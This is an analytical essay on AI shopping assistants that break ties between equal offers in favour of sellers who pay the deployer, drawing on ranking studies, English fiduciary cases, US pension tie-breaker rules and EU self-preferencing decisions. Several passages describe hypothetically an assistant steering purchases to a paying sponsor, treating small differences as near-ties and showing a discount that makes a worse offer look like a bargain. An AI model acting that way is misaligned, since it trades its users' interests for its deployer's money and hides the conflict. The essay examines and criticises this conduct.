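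Someone who checked these recommendations one by one would find no bias, but steering still raises prices and commissions. It gives each seller a reason to offer a higher commission, and sellers pass part of that cost on in their prices. Adding more sellers raises prices further. Consumers can still be better off than with no intermediary, but only if searching for themselves would be hard enough.

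In their online appendix, Teh and Wright also consider an intermediary that promises to recommend whichever product pays the highest commission. A seller can always win the recommendation by raising its price slightly and passing on nearly all of the increase as commission. Prices then climb until almost nobody wants to buy, which ruins the intermediary too. The intermediary can prevent this by capping prices and breaking ties in commission in favour of the product that is best for the consumer. With the right cap, it earns as much as a monopolist that owned every product, and the consumer pays a monopoly price even though the tie-break favours them.

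According to the appendix, prices and commissions fall when there is a penalty for unsuitable recommendations, and when a larger share of consumers compare all the products themselves and so can't be steered. In the simplest version of the model, an extra seller raises prices if fewer than half of consumers make these comparisons and lowers them if more than half do. Shopping agents could raise or lower that share, since an agent that works only for its user would compare every product, while one that ranks by commission would replace comparisons the user used to make.

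Favouring a seller can also lead it to improve what it offers. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, study consumers who rely on a biased intermediary to choose between sellers, and find that the effect of bias depends on how the sellers make their money. Under what they call conflict, sellers gain at the consumer's expense, for example by raising prices, so the favoured seller offers a worse deal and bias does harm. Under congruence, what is good for the consumer is also good for the seller. A free news site funded by advertising might be an example, if better articles keep readers on the site for longer. Favouring such a site brings it more readers, which gives it more reason to improve, and consumers can end up better off than they would be without bias. Two shops that sell the same kettle can compete on little except price, so they are much closer to conflict.

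### What position alone does

A deployer can favour a seller without choosing for the user, just by listing that seller higher. How much this helps is hard to measure because good products tend to be near the top already. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) avoids this problem by using data from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some visitors hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches from November 2012 to June 2013, about a third of them in random order.

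In the random lists, a hotel in one of the top five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than a similar hotel below twentieth place. That is a large effect, given the average click rate of about 4%. For places six to ten, the advantage was just under 3 points. Moving up ten places also added roughly 0.12 percentage points to the chance of a booking, against an average of about 0.3%. But once a traveller had clicked on a hotel, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it.

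People might click near the top because they expect better hotels there, or because scrolling takes effort. Ursu could separate these explanations because Expedia often placed advertisements for unnamed discount hotels at fixed points in the list. Such an advertisement pushes the next hotel down one place without changing its rank among the hotels. Travellers clicked less on hotels pushed down this way, which suggests that the effort of searching affects clicks. The 2018 version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average effect of position at $1.92.

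The data include only searches with at least one click, and Expedia added extra searches that ended in a booking, so comparisons between positions are more reliable than the overall rates. The data also describe people, and an agent that buys the first acceptable option skips the stage at which position no longer affected the choices of Ursu's travellers. The order of the list could therefore affect the agent's purchases more than it affected theirs.

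A ranking that maximises a platform's commission can also be good for its users. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) used the same Expedia data to build one ranking that maximised commission revenue, one that maximised bookings and one that maximised the benefit to consumers. All three rankings did better than both Expedia's own ranking and a random order on all three measures, and the differences between them were small. Earlier studies of the data had found larger conflicts between these goals. Greminger argues that appealing hotels gain the most bookings from a high position, so pushing expensive, unappealing ones would lose the platform too many sales.

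This is reassuring about platforms that charge every seller the same percentage, which is the case Greminger studied, excluding sponsored placements. It is much less reassuring about near-ties. A hotel site that promotes a poor hotel risks losing the booking, but a user who has asked for a $40 kettle will buy it whether the AI picks Alder or Birch, so the deployer loses no sale by choosing the seller that pays it.

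## Whether favouring a sponsor is wrong if the user loses nothing

A deployer whose assistant sends tied purchases to the shop that pays it has an obvious defence, which is that the user is no worse off. In full, it goes like this:

1. Alder's and Birch's offers are equally good for the user.
2. A choice that costs the user nothing does not wrong the user.
3. The choice does not wrong anyone else.
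4. So the deployer may let Alder's $2 fee settle the choice, and may keep the $2.

This argument is stronger than it may look, because the assistant has to buy from one of the two shops and the user's interests don't favour either. Choosing alphabetically would also send every sale to Alder, and few users would object. The US Department of Labor accepted similar reasoning about pension funds for about thirty years, and in November 2026 it proposed to stop accepting it.

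### Who says the offers are equal

The deployer's software, not the user, rated the options equal, and the deployer earns $2 more when the answer is "equal" than when it is "Birch is better".

Favouring a sponsor in apparent ties is not harmful merely because the assistant sometimes misjudges a tie. Suppose that among a few hundred supposed ties, Birch was actually better by $1.50 in ten cases and Alder was better by the same amount in another ten. Always buying from Alder would get ten purchases wrong and cost users $15. Tossing a coin would, on average, also get ten wrong and cost users $15.

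But the mistakes are unlikely to stay evenly split between Alder and Birch. If customers complain that Alder's parcels arrive dented and the deployer adds "arrives undamaged" to its criteria, ties become wins for Birch, and the deployer gives up $2 each time. Looking into the complaints therefore costs it money, so it may never do so, even if nobody lies. If this neglect leaves 20 missed differences in Birch's favour and five in Alder's, always choosing Alder costs users $30, while tossing a coin would cost them $18.75.

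A deployer can largely answer this objection by having someone who cannot see the fees judge the ties, but another objection remains. By offering $2 for the sale, Alder has shown that it would accept $38 for the kettle. A human buying agent who heard this might well ask Alder to take the $2 off the price, and Birch's $40 would then no longer be an equal offer. On this view, the shops tie only because the discount went to the deployer.

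The deployer can argue, probably correctly, that a user shopping alone would also have paid $40, because Alder is paying for an introduction and would never give every customer $2 off. But this user was shopping through an assistant that places millions of orders and so has more bargaining power than any of its users.

### Profits that cost the client nothing

In English law, a fiduciary, such as a trustee, may not keep a profit made from that position unless the person they act for knew the facts and agreed to it. This rule applies even if that person lost nothing.

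The best-known case is *Boardman v Phipps*, which the House of Lords decided in 1966. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a textile company that was doing badly. Tom Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, a member of the family, thought they could improve the company if they controlled it. The trust could not buy more shares without a court's permission, and its most active trustee did not want to. So the two men bought most of the remaining shares with their own money, relying partly on information they got while representing the trust. They reorganised the company, and the trust gained about £47,000 on its shares while the two men gained about £75,000 on theirs.

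John Phipps, another beneficiary, sued, and the Lords held by three votes to two that the men had to hand over their profit. The judges accepted that both had acted honestly and allowed them generous payment for their work. Lord Upjohn, dissenting, saw no real possibility of a conflict of interest, because the trust was never going to buy the shares.

The rule is strict because clients can rarely see what their fiduciary did or why, and a court may not be able to work it out later. The UK Supreme Court declined to relax it in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), ruling that fiduciaries cannot keep a profit by showing that they would have made it anyway. So if fiduciary rules applied, it would be no defence that the assistant chooses shops alphabetically and would have bought from Alder without the fee.

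*FHR European Ventures* (2014) is closer to the kettle example. A firm negotiating the purchase of a Monte Carlo hotel for a group of buyers took a €10 million commission from the seller without the buyers' informed consent. The Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the buyers.

If the same rule covered shopping assistants, the $2 would belong to the user. Whether the user loses anything would then depend on the comparison. The user loses nothing compared with buying from Birch, but loses $2 compared with having an assistant that hands over what it receives.

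Not everyone who helps with a purchase is a fiduciary. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the Supreme Court considered car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, since they were plainly selling cars for their own profit and had not undertaken to put the customer first. One customer still won under a consumer credit statute. His lender had paid the dealer a commission equal to 55% of the total charge for his credit, and nobody had properly told him about it.

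An assistant on a shop's website is like the car dealer. A general assistant that its maker advertises as the user's agent is harder to classify, because the user may reasonably think it has the same role as the hotel negotiator.

### AI developers as fiduciaries

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues that the companies behind AI assistants can owe their users loyalty. This claim is about what companies ought to owe, and it goes further than current law. The duty comes from an undertaking to act in the user's interest, which a company can make through a product's design without signing anything. If its assistant is presented as acting for the user and invites reliance, the company has made such an undertaking, even if the terms of service deny it.

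The paper gives three signs of a strong undertaking: what the system is for, how much the user confides in it, and how long the company expects the relationship to last. By these signs, the undertaking is strong for a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and told many personal details, and much weaker for a tool that someone opens once to find a kettle. The duties fall on whoever controls the relevant features, so they can apply to a company that deploys a model it did not train.

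Of the four duties in this account, loyalty most directly contradicts the claim that favouring a sponsor is acceptable if the user loses nothing. A conflict of interest breaches loyalty "regardless of whether it produces harm". The paper's example is a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from. She has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision that was not based on her own interest.

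The duty of care is relevant to the dented parcels. A fiduciary breaches this duty by failing to learn something relevant that they could have learned, even if their decisions turn out to be correct. The duty of candour requires a fiduciary to disclose what beneficiaries need to know to protect their interests. This matters even when the user loses nothing, because a user who doesn't know about the fee has no reason to check whether the options really were equally good.

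It is less clear that, on this account, using a fee to settle a true tie is wrong. The paper allows companies to make money, but objects when they trade users' interests against their own. It says the conflict arises when what benefits the company and what benefits the user "come apart", which does not happen when the choice is between two identical kettles at $40.

The best answer is that the deployer runs a single system for all purchases, including those where Birch is better, and the same system determines which purchases count as ties. The fee gives the deployer an interest in all those decisions, so the conflict of interest exists even when a particular sale is harmless. This seems to me a correct reading of the theory, but it makes the objection much more about how the deployer runs its business than about the user who bought the kettle.

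The paper says a company must eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if it can do neither. For the kettle, charging every seller the same fee would eliminate the conflict between sellers, and keeping the fees out of the program that chooses would neutralise it. The paper is mainly about engagement, where it argues that neutralising is hard because companies train their models on the measure that creates the conflict. A sales fee is easier to separate from the advice, at least if nobody has trained the model on completed sales.

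Critics of treating technology companies as fiduciaries, such as Lina Khan and David Pozen, doubt that anyone could enforce the duties at such a scale and worry that the label would displace stronger regulation. Others, following Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, regard fiduciary duties as the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained. On that view, an assistant may favour a paying sponsor between equally good options if users would have agreed to it, and many might have, in return for a free assistant or a share of the money.

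### What Birch can complain about

Losing a sale it might have had does not show that anyone wronged Birch. Shops lose sales to each other every day, and Birch had no right to this one. If ties were broken by a fair coin toss, Birch would get only about half of the tied purchases.

Birch has a stronger complaint about how it lost. If the deployer tells sellers that it ranks them on price and service, Birch may spend money improving both without knowing that a payment decides close cases. Birch could also point out that many countries make it a crime to secretly pay a company's purchasing manager to favour one supplier, even if the company pays no more as a result. The comparison is imperfect, because a purchasing manager who takes such a payment betrays an employer, and people can dispute whether the deployer owes the user a similar duty.

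Birch's complaint is much weaker if the fee is open and any seller can pay it on the same terms. But other shoppers may still pay more if sellers add the fee to their prices. So the claim that the choice wrongs nobody else is hardest to defend when the deal is secret or exclusive, or when the assistant handles enough sales to affect the whole market.

### Best interest, consent and free assistants

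The legal scholar John Langbein made the best-known case for relaxing the strict rule in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005). Under the traditional "sole interest" standard, a trustee who had a conflict of interest loses the case, and the court does not ask whether the deal was good for the beneficiary. Langbein proposed a "best interest" standard, under which trustees could defend themselves by proving that the deal was in the beneficiary's best interest. He argued that the strict rule dated from a time when courts were bad at establishing facts, and that they now have much better evidence. He also noted that the law already makes many exceptions, such as letting banks invest trust money in their own funds.

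A deployer could meet Langbein's standard in a true tie, since no other purchase would have served the user better, but it would have to prove the tie. The proposal fits shopping assistants badly because nobody will sue over a $40 kettle, as a beneficiary might over a family fortune, so in most cases no court would examine the deployer's proof. Melanie Leslie, who defended the strict rule against Langbein, stressed how hard it already is for trust beneficiaries to monitor their trustees, and users see even less of what an assistant does.

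Consent is a simpler answer. Even under the strict rule, clients who know the facts can let a fiduciary keep a profit. Boardman had written to the beneficiaries about his plans, but the courts found that he had not told John Phipps enough. A sentence deep in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough for informed consent. According to October Three (2026), a pensions consultancy, US officials took a similar view of firms that advise pension funds on shareholder votes. In April 2026 they warned these firms that "mere written disclaimers" do not necessarily settle whether they are fiduciaries.

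When two options are equally good for the user, consent should be easy to get, because the user has little reason to refuse. The deployer could ask once, during setup, "If two shops are equally good for you, may we choose the one that pays us?" A deployer that never asks may only want a shorter sign-up, or it may expect users to say no or to ask for some of the money.

Deployers can also argue that the fees fund a free assistant. This matters most to people who could not afford a subscription, and giving up a few cents on some purchases may be a good bargain for them. But this argument only justifies charging sellers, and a deployer could charge them all the same fee without favouring any of them. A uniform fee might raise less money, though, because sellers may pay extra to win ties. A neutral assistant might then have to show more advertisements or charge its users.

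### How US pension law wrote a rule for ties

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, known as ERISA, governs the retirement plans of private employers in the United States. The people who choose a plan's investments are fiduciaries and must act solely in the interest of its members. Some have also wanted to use the money for social aims, such as creating union jobs or slowing climate change. Since 1994 the Department of Labor has repeatedly changed its guidance to fiduciaries on choosing between equally good investments.

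The Department of Labor's *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* explains in a footnote that the 1994 guidance dealt with "economically targeted investments", which fiduciaries select partly for benefits other than the return to the plan. A fiduciary could choose one if its expected return matched that of available alternatives with similar risk. The guidance required no special record.

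In 2008 the Department of Labor tightened its position and gave reasons close to the harmlessness argument. It reasoned that fiduciaries have to invest in something, that ERISA does not specify how to choose between economically equal investments, and that the plan is protected because the investments are equal. But it warned that fiduciaries would rarely be able to show they had complied without a written analysis, made at the time, that found the investments equal. In 2015 it withdrew this guidance and returned to the 1994 approach. The department has since acknowledged that about 40 years of changes in tone between administrations contributed to confusion.

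**The 2020 rule**, from the first Trump administration, required fiduciaries to decide on financial factors alone but kept an exception for ties. Mercer's *DOL finalizes rule on selecting plan investments* explains that investments could count as tied without being identical in risk, return and fees, as long as the fiduciary could not distinguish between them on financial grounds.

The department thought such ties would be rare, and it required a fiduciary who relied on one to write down why financial factors had not settled the choice, how the investment compared with the alternatives, and how the social factor was consistent with the members' financial interests. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Final Rule for Selecting Retirement Plan Investments Leaves ESG Behind*, this requirement was meant to "safeguard against the risk that fiduciaries will improperly find economic equivalence".

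In the kettle example, this would require the deployer to record that price, delivery and returns gave no reason to prefer either shop, and to explain how receiving a $2 payment was consistent with the user's interests. That explanation would be hard to write unless the deployer shared the money with the user or could show that the money paid for the service.

The Biden administration's 2022 rule let a fiduciary use social benefits to break a tie after prudently concluding that the investments "equally serve the financial interests of the plan" over the appropriate period. The law firm Covington (2022) notes that the fiduciary still could not accept a lower expected return or more risk in exchange for the social benefit. But the investments no longer had to be indistinguishable, according to the Groom Law Group. Two funds could differ in many ways and still serve the plan equally well.

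That is a more realistic test, but it leaves more to judgment. A fiduciary who cannot rank two very different funds may conclude that they are equal when, as with the mountain and seaside holidays, they may not be. The 2022 rule also dropped the special paperwork, leaving only a general duty to document a plan's affairs prudently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor Guidance and Regulations on Selecting Private-Sector Pension Plan Investments* (2023). The department had proposed requiring plans to tell their members when a social benefit had broken a tie, but left this out of the final version.

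Some critics rejected any tie-breaker. Chantel Sheaks of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that considering anyone else's interest when investing is disloyal in itself, which is the sole-interest standard.

Utah and about two dozen other states sued in January 2023. Congress voted to rescind the rule that spring, but President Biden vetoed the measure. In September a federal court in Texas upheld the rule, finding that it "changes little in substance" from the 2020 version, so the loosening may have been mostly in wording and paperwork. An appeals court ordered a fresh review in July 2024, after the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Texas judge upheld the rule again in February 2025, this time without deferring to the department. The states appealed, and in May 2025 the department, now under the second Trump administration, told the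 appeals court that it would write a new rule.

In another Texas case, *Spence v. American Airlines*, a judge found in January 2025 that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty by failing to monitor how BlackRock, which managed much of its employees' retirement money, was using shareholder votes to pursue social aims. October Three reports that the judge awarded no damages because the employees could not show that the breach had caused them a loss. He still restricted the airline's future conduct and ordered extensive disclosures.

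The Department of Labor's 2026 proposal would remove the tie-breaker, according to Almazora's *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (2026). The proposal went to the White House for review on June 30. Officials announced it on November 23, and it appeared in the Federal Register the next day, with 60 days for comments. The 2022 rule stays in place until the department issues a final one.

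| Version | What counts as a tie | Record required |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 guidance, restored in 2015 | Expected return matches that of alternatives with similar risk | Nothing special |
| 2008 guidance | Investments have equal economic value to the plan | In practice, a written analysis from the time of the decision |
| 2020 rule | Financial factors alone do not distinguish the investments | Why they did not, how the investments compare, and how the social factor fits members' interests |
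| 2022 rule | Investments equally serve the plan's financial interests over the appropriate period | Only the general duty to document |
| 2026 proposal | No tie-break allowed on social grounds | In practice, evidence that the decision rested on risk and return |

The department proposed the change because it thinks the tie-breaker does not fit the statute and that fiduciaries could use it to disguise personal preferences, according to an automated summary, AiSeek's *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026). One of its advisers, Jack Lund, had earlier argued that any purpose besides protecting workers, once allowed, would eventually take over investment decisions. Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026) quotes him as favouring a complete ban on considering anything except retirement benefits.

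The proposal would not ban funds that follow environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria, according to International Business Times' *Trump Moves To Rewrite 401(k) Investment Rules. ESG Considerations Face New Restrictions* (2026). A fiduciary could still choose one on financial grounds, though a department official expects this to happen "very rarely". Only about 5% of 401(k) plans, the most common kind of workplace retirement account, offered an ESG fund in 2025. The department expects more than $15 billion to leave ESG funds, about half of what ERISA plans hold in them, according to As You Sow's *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026).

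As You Sow, which campaigns for shareholder action on social issues, opposes the proposal, but mostly argues that ESG funds make more money in the long run. If they do, a fiduciary could choose them on financial grounds and would not need a tie-breaker. The department suspects that many of the ties are not real. Neither side does much to defend choosing between two really equal funds on social grounds.

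When social reasons are banned as a tie-breaker, a fiduciary with two equally good funds and room for one must still pick, and can toss a coin or take the first on the list. The ban is easier to enforce than a test of whether two funds were truly equal, but a fiduciary who wants the ESG fund can still find a small financial reason to prefer it.

Pension law also favours the deployer less than this history may suggest. In all these versions, the tie-break served a social aim. With specific exemptions, ERISA separately prohibits fiduciaries from taking payments for themselves from parties that do business with the plan. Even in 1994 or 2022, a fiduciary could not have chosen one of two equal funds because it paid him $2.

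### When the user gets half

Suppose the deployer discloses the fee and shares it with the user. The order screen displays, "Alder pays us $2 for this sale, and $1 of it comes off your price." The user would pay $39 at Alder or $40 at Birch.

Alder's lower price breaks the tie, so an assistant choosing only for the user's benefit would also buy from Alder. Birch has lost on price, and can respond if the deployer accepts fees from it on the same terms. The arrangement is disclosed, and a user who sees it and approves the order has probably consented to the deployer keeping the other dollar. The judges in *Boardman* also let the two men keep something for their work, although the court set that amount, whereas the deployer sets its own.

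If an employee buys the kettle for an office with the employer's money, and the $1 goes to the employee's own account as a reward, the employee has taken a commission on the employer's purchase. The deployer should then have made its disclosure to the employer, not the employee.

Sharing the fee also leaves part of the conflict. Suppose Birch cuts its price to $38.80, which is 20 cents less than Alder's price even after the user's $1 share of the fee is deducted. The deployer still earns $1 if the assistant buys from Alder and nothing if it buys from Birch. If the assistant treats differences of up to 50 cents as near-ties, it can choose Alder. The screen will truthfully show $1 off, which makes the worse offer look like a bargain. An assistant that counted the user's dollar but not the deployer's would buy from Birch.

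## Self-preferencing cases about search results, marketplaces and dispatch

Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own products over rival products that it also ranks or sells. US regulators dealt with it on airline booking screens in the 1980s, and authorities elsewhere have since done so in web search, online marketplaces and taxi apps. The question for ties in each case is whether a breach required the favoured product to be worse than its rivals, or whether favouring it among equals was enough.

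### Airline booking screens

In the mid-1970s, American Airlines and United Airlines began installing terminals for their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agents' offices. An agent could type in a route and a date, see flights from many airlines, and book any of them.

Several airlines often flew the same route at about the same time for the same fare, so many flights were tied or nearly tied. The system still had to list one first, and a screen held only a few flights. Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) reports that agents made about 90% of their bookings from the first screen.

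The airlines that owned the systems could therefore win passengers through the order of the list. Typically, a system scored each flight on features such as the gap between its departure and the requested time, then added a penalty if an airline other than the owner operated it. Suppose a passenger asks for a 9:00 flight and the penalty equals 20 minutes (an invented figure). A rival's 9:00 flight then ranks below the owner's 9:15 flight. If both flights leave at 9:00, the penalty only breaks the tie in the owner's favor. Other airlines could pay to become "co-hosts" and get a better position, so the screens also had sponsored options. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place".

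In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, adopted rules for these displays. Each airline-owned system had to offer a main display that ordered flights without using any factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity". Owners could choose other criteria, such as departure time or length of journey, but had to apply them the same way to every airline, including themselves. They also had to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used and how much weight each carried. United challenged the rules in court and lost in 1985.

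Under these rules, nobody had to show that the favoured flight was worse. If two flights had the same departure time, duration and fare, a system that listed its owner's first because of who owned it was breaking the rules, even though the passenger lost nothing. Listing tied flights alphabetically by airline would probably have broken them too, since the order would depend on the airline's name. (It would also have suited American.)

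The rules did not stop owners from choosing criteria that suited them. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe systems that preferred connecting flights on a single airline. This favoured airlines with large domestic networks, such as the ones that owned the systems, although the criterion sounds neutral and many passengers do like such connections. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, dropped the rules in 2004. By then US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems.

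### Google Shopping

A comparison-shopping service lets users compare offers from many shops. Google runs one, and its search engine also ranks links to rival services. In 2017 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position in search to favour its own service.

The Commission objected to the combination of two practices. Google showed its own shopping results in a box with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the page. Rival comparison services could appear only as ordinary links, and Google's ranking algorithms tended to push those links down. The best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results, while the first page gets about 95% of clicks. Moving a result from first to third place on the first page cut its clicks by about half.

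Google answered that the box was an improvement, designed to give users the pictures and prices they wanted and not to hurt rivals. It also argued that the Commission was in effect making it share a facility with competitors. EU law normally requires this only if competitors cannot do without the facility, and the Commission had not applied that test.

Google lost in the EU's General Court in 2021 and in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in September 2024. The General Court accepted that a search engine may prefer better results to worse ones, but it found that Google had favoured its own shopping service because it was Google's. A rival could not get into the shopping box on the same terms, however relevant its results were. The Commission therefore did not have to prove that Google's shopping results were worse than its rivals'.

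In its 2024 judgment, the Court of Justice said that a dominant company does not automatically break the law by treating its own products better than its competitors'. Whether it does depends on the circumstances. In Google's case, rival services got much of their traffic from Google and could not easily replace it, and users mostly clicked on the first few results. Google's conduct discriminated against these rivals and could shut them out of the market.

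Under ordinary EU competition law, then, a company can break the law by favouring its own product even if that product is no worse than its rivals, but only if the company is dominant and the favouring is likely to affect competition. If a dominant search engine used ownership only to break the occasional exact tie, an authority would have trouble showing that this could drive anyone out of business. That would be easier to show if nearly every comparison ended in a near-tie, as it might for shops selling the same kettle.

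Google's rivals have since used the 2017 decision to claim damages. PYMNTS, a news site about payments, reports that proceedings in the UK concern whether rivals lost money because of Google's conduct. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that in July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna, which owns a comparison service.

### The Digital Markets Act and the 2026 decision

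The Google Shopping case took seven years from decision to final judgment. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 is meant to work faster by setting fixed rules for "gatekeepers", which are very large platforms designated by the Commission. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from others, and requires it to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

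On July 23, 2026, the Commission found that Google had been breaking this rule in Search since it began to apply in March 2024. It fined the company €460 million for this and €430 million in a separate decision about the Google Play app store. The search decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games, including a version of solitaire that people can play on the results page.

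According to PPC Land, the Commission had to establish whether Google was offering a service distinct from search, whether others offered similar services that Google also ranked, and whether Google treated its own more favourably.

A group of results becomes a distinct service if users can do more with it than search, for example filter hotels by price and start a booking. The source of the results can also make it a distinct service. Google fills its sports panel mostly with data licensed from a limited group of suppliers, and the Commission held that this isn't searching the web.

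Google argued that two services are similar only if users would accept one in place of the other. The Commission rejected this and compared what the services do. It counted every kind of prominence as favourable treatment, including pictures, extra information and more ways to interact with a result. For example, on some pages about local businesses, the directions button opens Google Maps, and no competing map gets such a link.

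The Commission also held that it didn't need to investigate whether the conduct had harmed anyone. Article 6(5) is therefore as strict as the airline rules. Favouring one of several equally good services is enough for a breach, even if rivals lose no business. Google may still put its own service first if it wins on criteria that apply equally to everyone. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, said in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) that the best products should succeed "because they're better", not because of who owns the search engine, but that principle can't decide between products that are equally good.

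Google had 60 days to comply and risked further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it was late. The Commission let Google choose whether to give similar rivals the same prominence or remove that prominence from its own services.

Google described the result as a loss for users. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act* that the company was having to "strip away" features such as instant prices for hotels and flights. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer, had already answered a similar claim from Google in 2025. He argued that the law never required Google to remove these features and that the company had chosen to do so, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026).

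The same article gives some evidence that earlier changes hurt users and hotels. In a survey of 5,000 Europeans that Google cited, 60% said they had to search longer than before the Act. Mirai, a hotel technology company, found that hotels in regions under the Act lost 30% of their clicks and 36% of their direct bookings compared with hotels elsewhere. Both findings concern the way Google chose to comply, so they don't show what would have happened if it had opened its boxes to rivals.

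In September 2026, Google redesigned its European search results so that rivals such as Expedia and Booking.com could appear before its own services (Mehta, 2026, *Google Search is being forced to change*). A Google official told Reuters that the changes were the "largest reduction in quality of service" in the history of Google Search (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality*).

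Treating Google and its rivals equally does not settle how the other companies should rank against each other. For example, a hotel and a booking site that sells its rooms both want the top place. In CER's *Joint Statement* (2026), groups representing railways, airlines and hotels welcomed the decision, but they do not want Google to comply by favouring intermediaries over the companies that run the trains and hotels. The September redesign added sections for direct suppliers and reworked those for comparison sites, according to Southern's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (2026).

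Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against the search decision. In September it confirmed that it was appealing two other Commission orders, which require it to open Android to rival AI software and share search data with competitors, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Public reports do not make clear whether it has appealed that decision on search.

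The finding leaves out AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its search results, and AI Mode, its conversational version of search. The Commission gave no reason, saying only that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and that talks would continue. Timing probably explains much of the omission. The Commission opened the case in March 2024 and sent Google its preliminary findings on March 19, 2025, about a week before AI Overviews reached the first EU countries. Adding the AI features would probably have required new findings and another round of replies from Google.

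The law is also unsettled on whether an AI summary is a separate service from search. If it is just another form of search result, Google isn't favouring a separate service by putting it at the top. PPC Land notes that a Frankfurt court read the concept of a separate product narrowly in a case about an AI Overview, while acknowledging that the question remains open. Publishers lose visitors when people read a summary instead of an article, and they want the Commission to apply the principle to both products (European Publishers Council, *Leading European Publishers Welcome European Commission's DMA decision Against Google for Self-Preferencing*, 2026).

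### Amazon's featured offer

Comparison services and hotel listings differ, so people can always dispute whether two of them are equally good. This is much harder to dispute with Amazon's featured offer, or Buy Box, because the competing sellers offer the same product. Amazon puts them on one product page and chooses one of them. A shopper who clicks "Add to Cart" buys from that seller, and the others appear in a list that few people open. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that about 98% of Amazon purchases are made through the Buy Box.

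Amazon is often one of the sellers. Suppose Alder, Birch and Amazon's own retail business all offer the same kettle on the page. Amazon then has the same choice as the shopping assistant, and it too can gain, because its retail business might make the sale.

According to Amazon, the choice depends mainly on price including delivery, delivery speed, availability, and the seller's record with customers, but it doesn't publish the weights. A seller that pays Amazon to store and deliver its products will usually do better on delivery. Using delivery speed as a criterion can therefore favour Amazon's logistics business indirectly, just as counting Instant Checkout could favour merchants that paid OpenAI a fee. Italy's competition authority fined Amazon more than €1.1 billion in 2021 for reserving marketplace benefits, including a better chance of winning the box, for sellers that used its logistics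 service.

The European Commission reached a preliminary view that Amazon's rules for the Buy Box favoured its own retail business and sellers that used its logistics. Amazon disagreed but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in December 2022. The Commission closed the case without a fine or a finding that Amazon had broken the law.

Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when ranking offers for the Buy Box, and to show a second offer alongside the winner if the two differed enough in price or delivery. The first promise lasts five years and the second seven, and an independent trustee monitors both. The promises cover the European Economic Area except Italy, which had its own case.

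Equal treatment covers exact ties, since Amazon cannot use its ownership of one offer to choose it over an identical one. Displaying a second offer doesn't help in a tie, because if Birch matches the winner on price and delivery, its offer isn't different enough to appear next to the winner's. This makes sense for shoppers, who learn little from seeing the same deal twice. But whether Birch's offer is featured then depends on a choice that neither Birch nor the shopper can observe.

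The main US case is based on harm to shoppers, through higher prices and worse products, rather than on favouritism among equally good options. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it illegally maintains a monopoly. They say Amazon takes the Buy Box away from sellers that charge less on other websites, which discourages sellers from cutting prices anywhere. They also allege that Amazon places its own products above others in search results even when it knows the others are better. In 2024 the judge dismissed some of the states' claims but let most of the case proceed, and he later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

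### Measuring Amazon's rankings

Amazon sells products under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) tested whether these products rank higher in search results than similar products from other companies.

Amazon can show different people different results, so the researchers recruited a panel of shoppers who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, which products appeared and in what positions. The researchers then compared Amazon's brands with other products in the results, controlling for observable features such as price and customer ratings.

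Amazon's brands ranked higher than products that looked similar on these measures. The researchers found that this advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products, whose sellers pay for a better position.

That is a substantial advantage, but it doesn't prove that Amazon's ranking program takes brand ownership into account. The products were equal only on what the researchers could measure. Amazon also knows how often customers return a product and how often people who view it buy it. If shoppers trust Amazon Basics more than an unfamiliar brand with the same rating, a program that ranked products by expected sales would put Amazon Basics higher even if no one had programmed it to favor Amazon's brands.

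The controls can also hide favouritism. A product that has been near the top for years will have sold more and collected more reviews. If researchers compare it only with products that have as many reviews, they leave out part of the benefit it got from its high position.

The study also doesn't show whether shoppers lost anything, because the ranking data would look the same whether Amazon's products were equally good or worse in some way that ratings don't measure.

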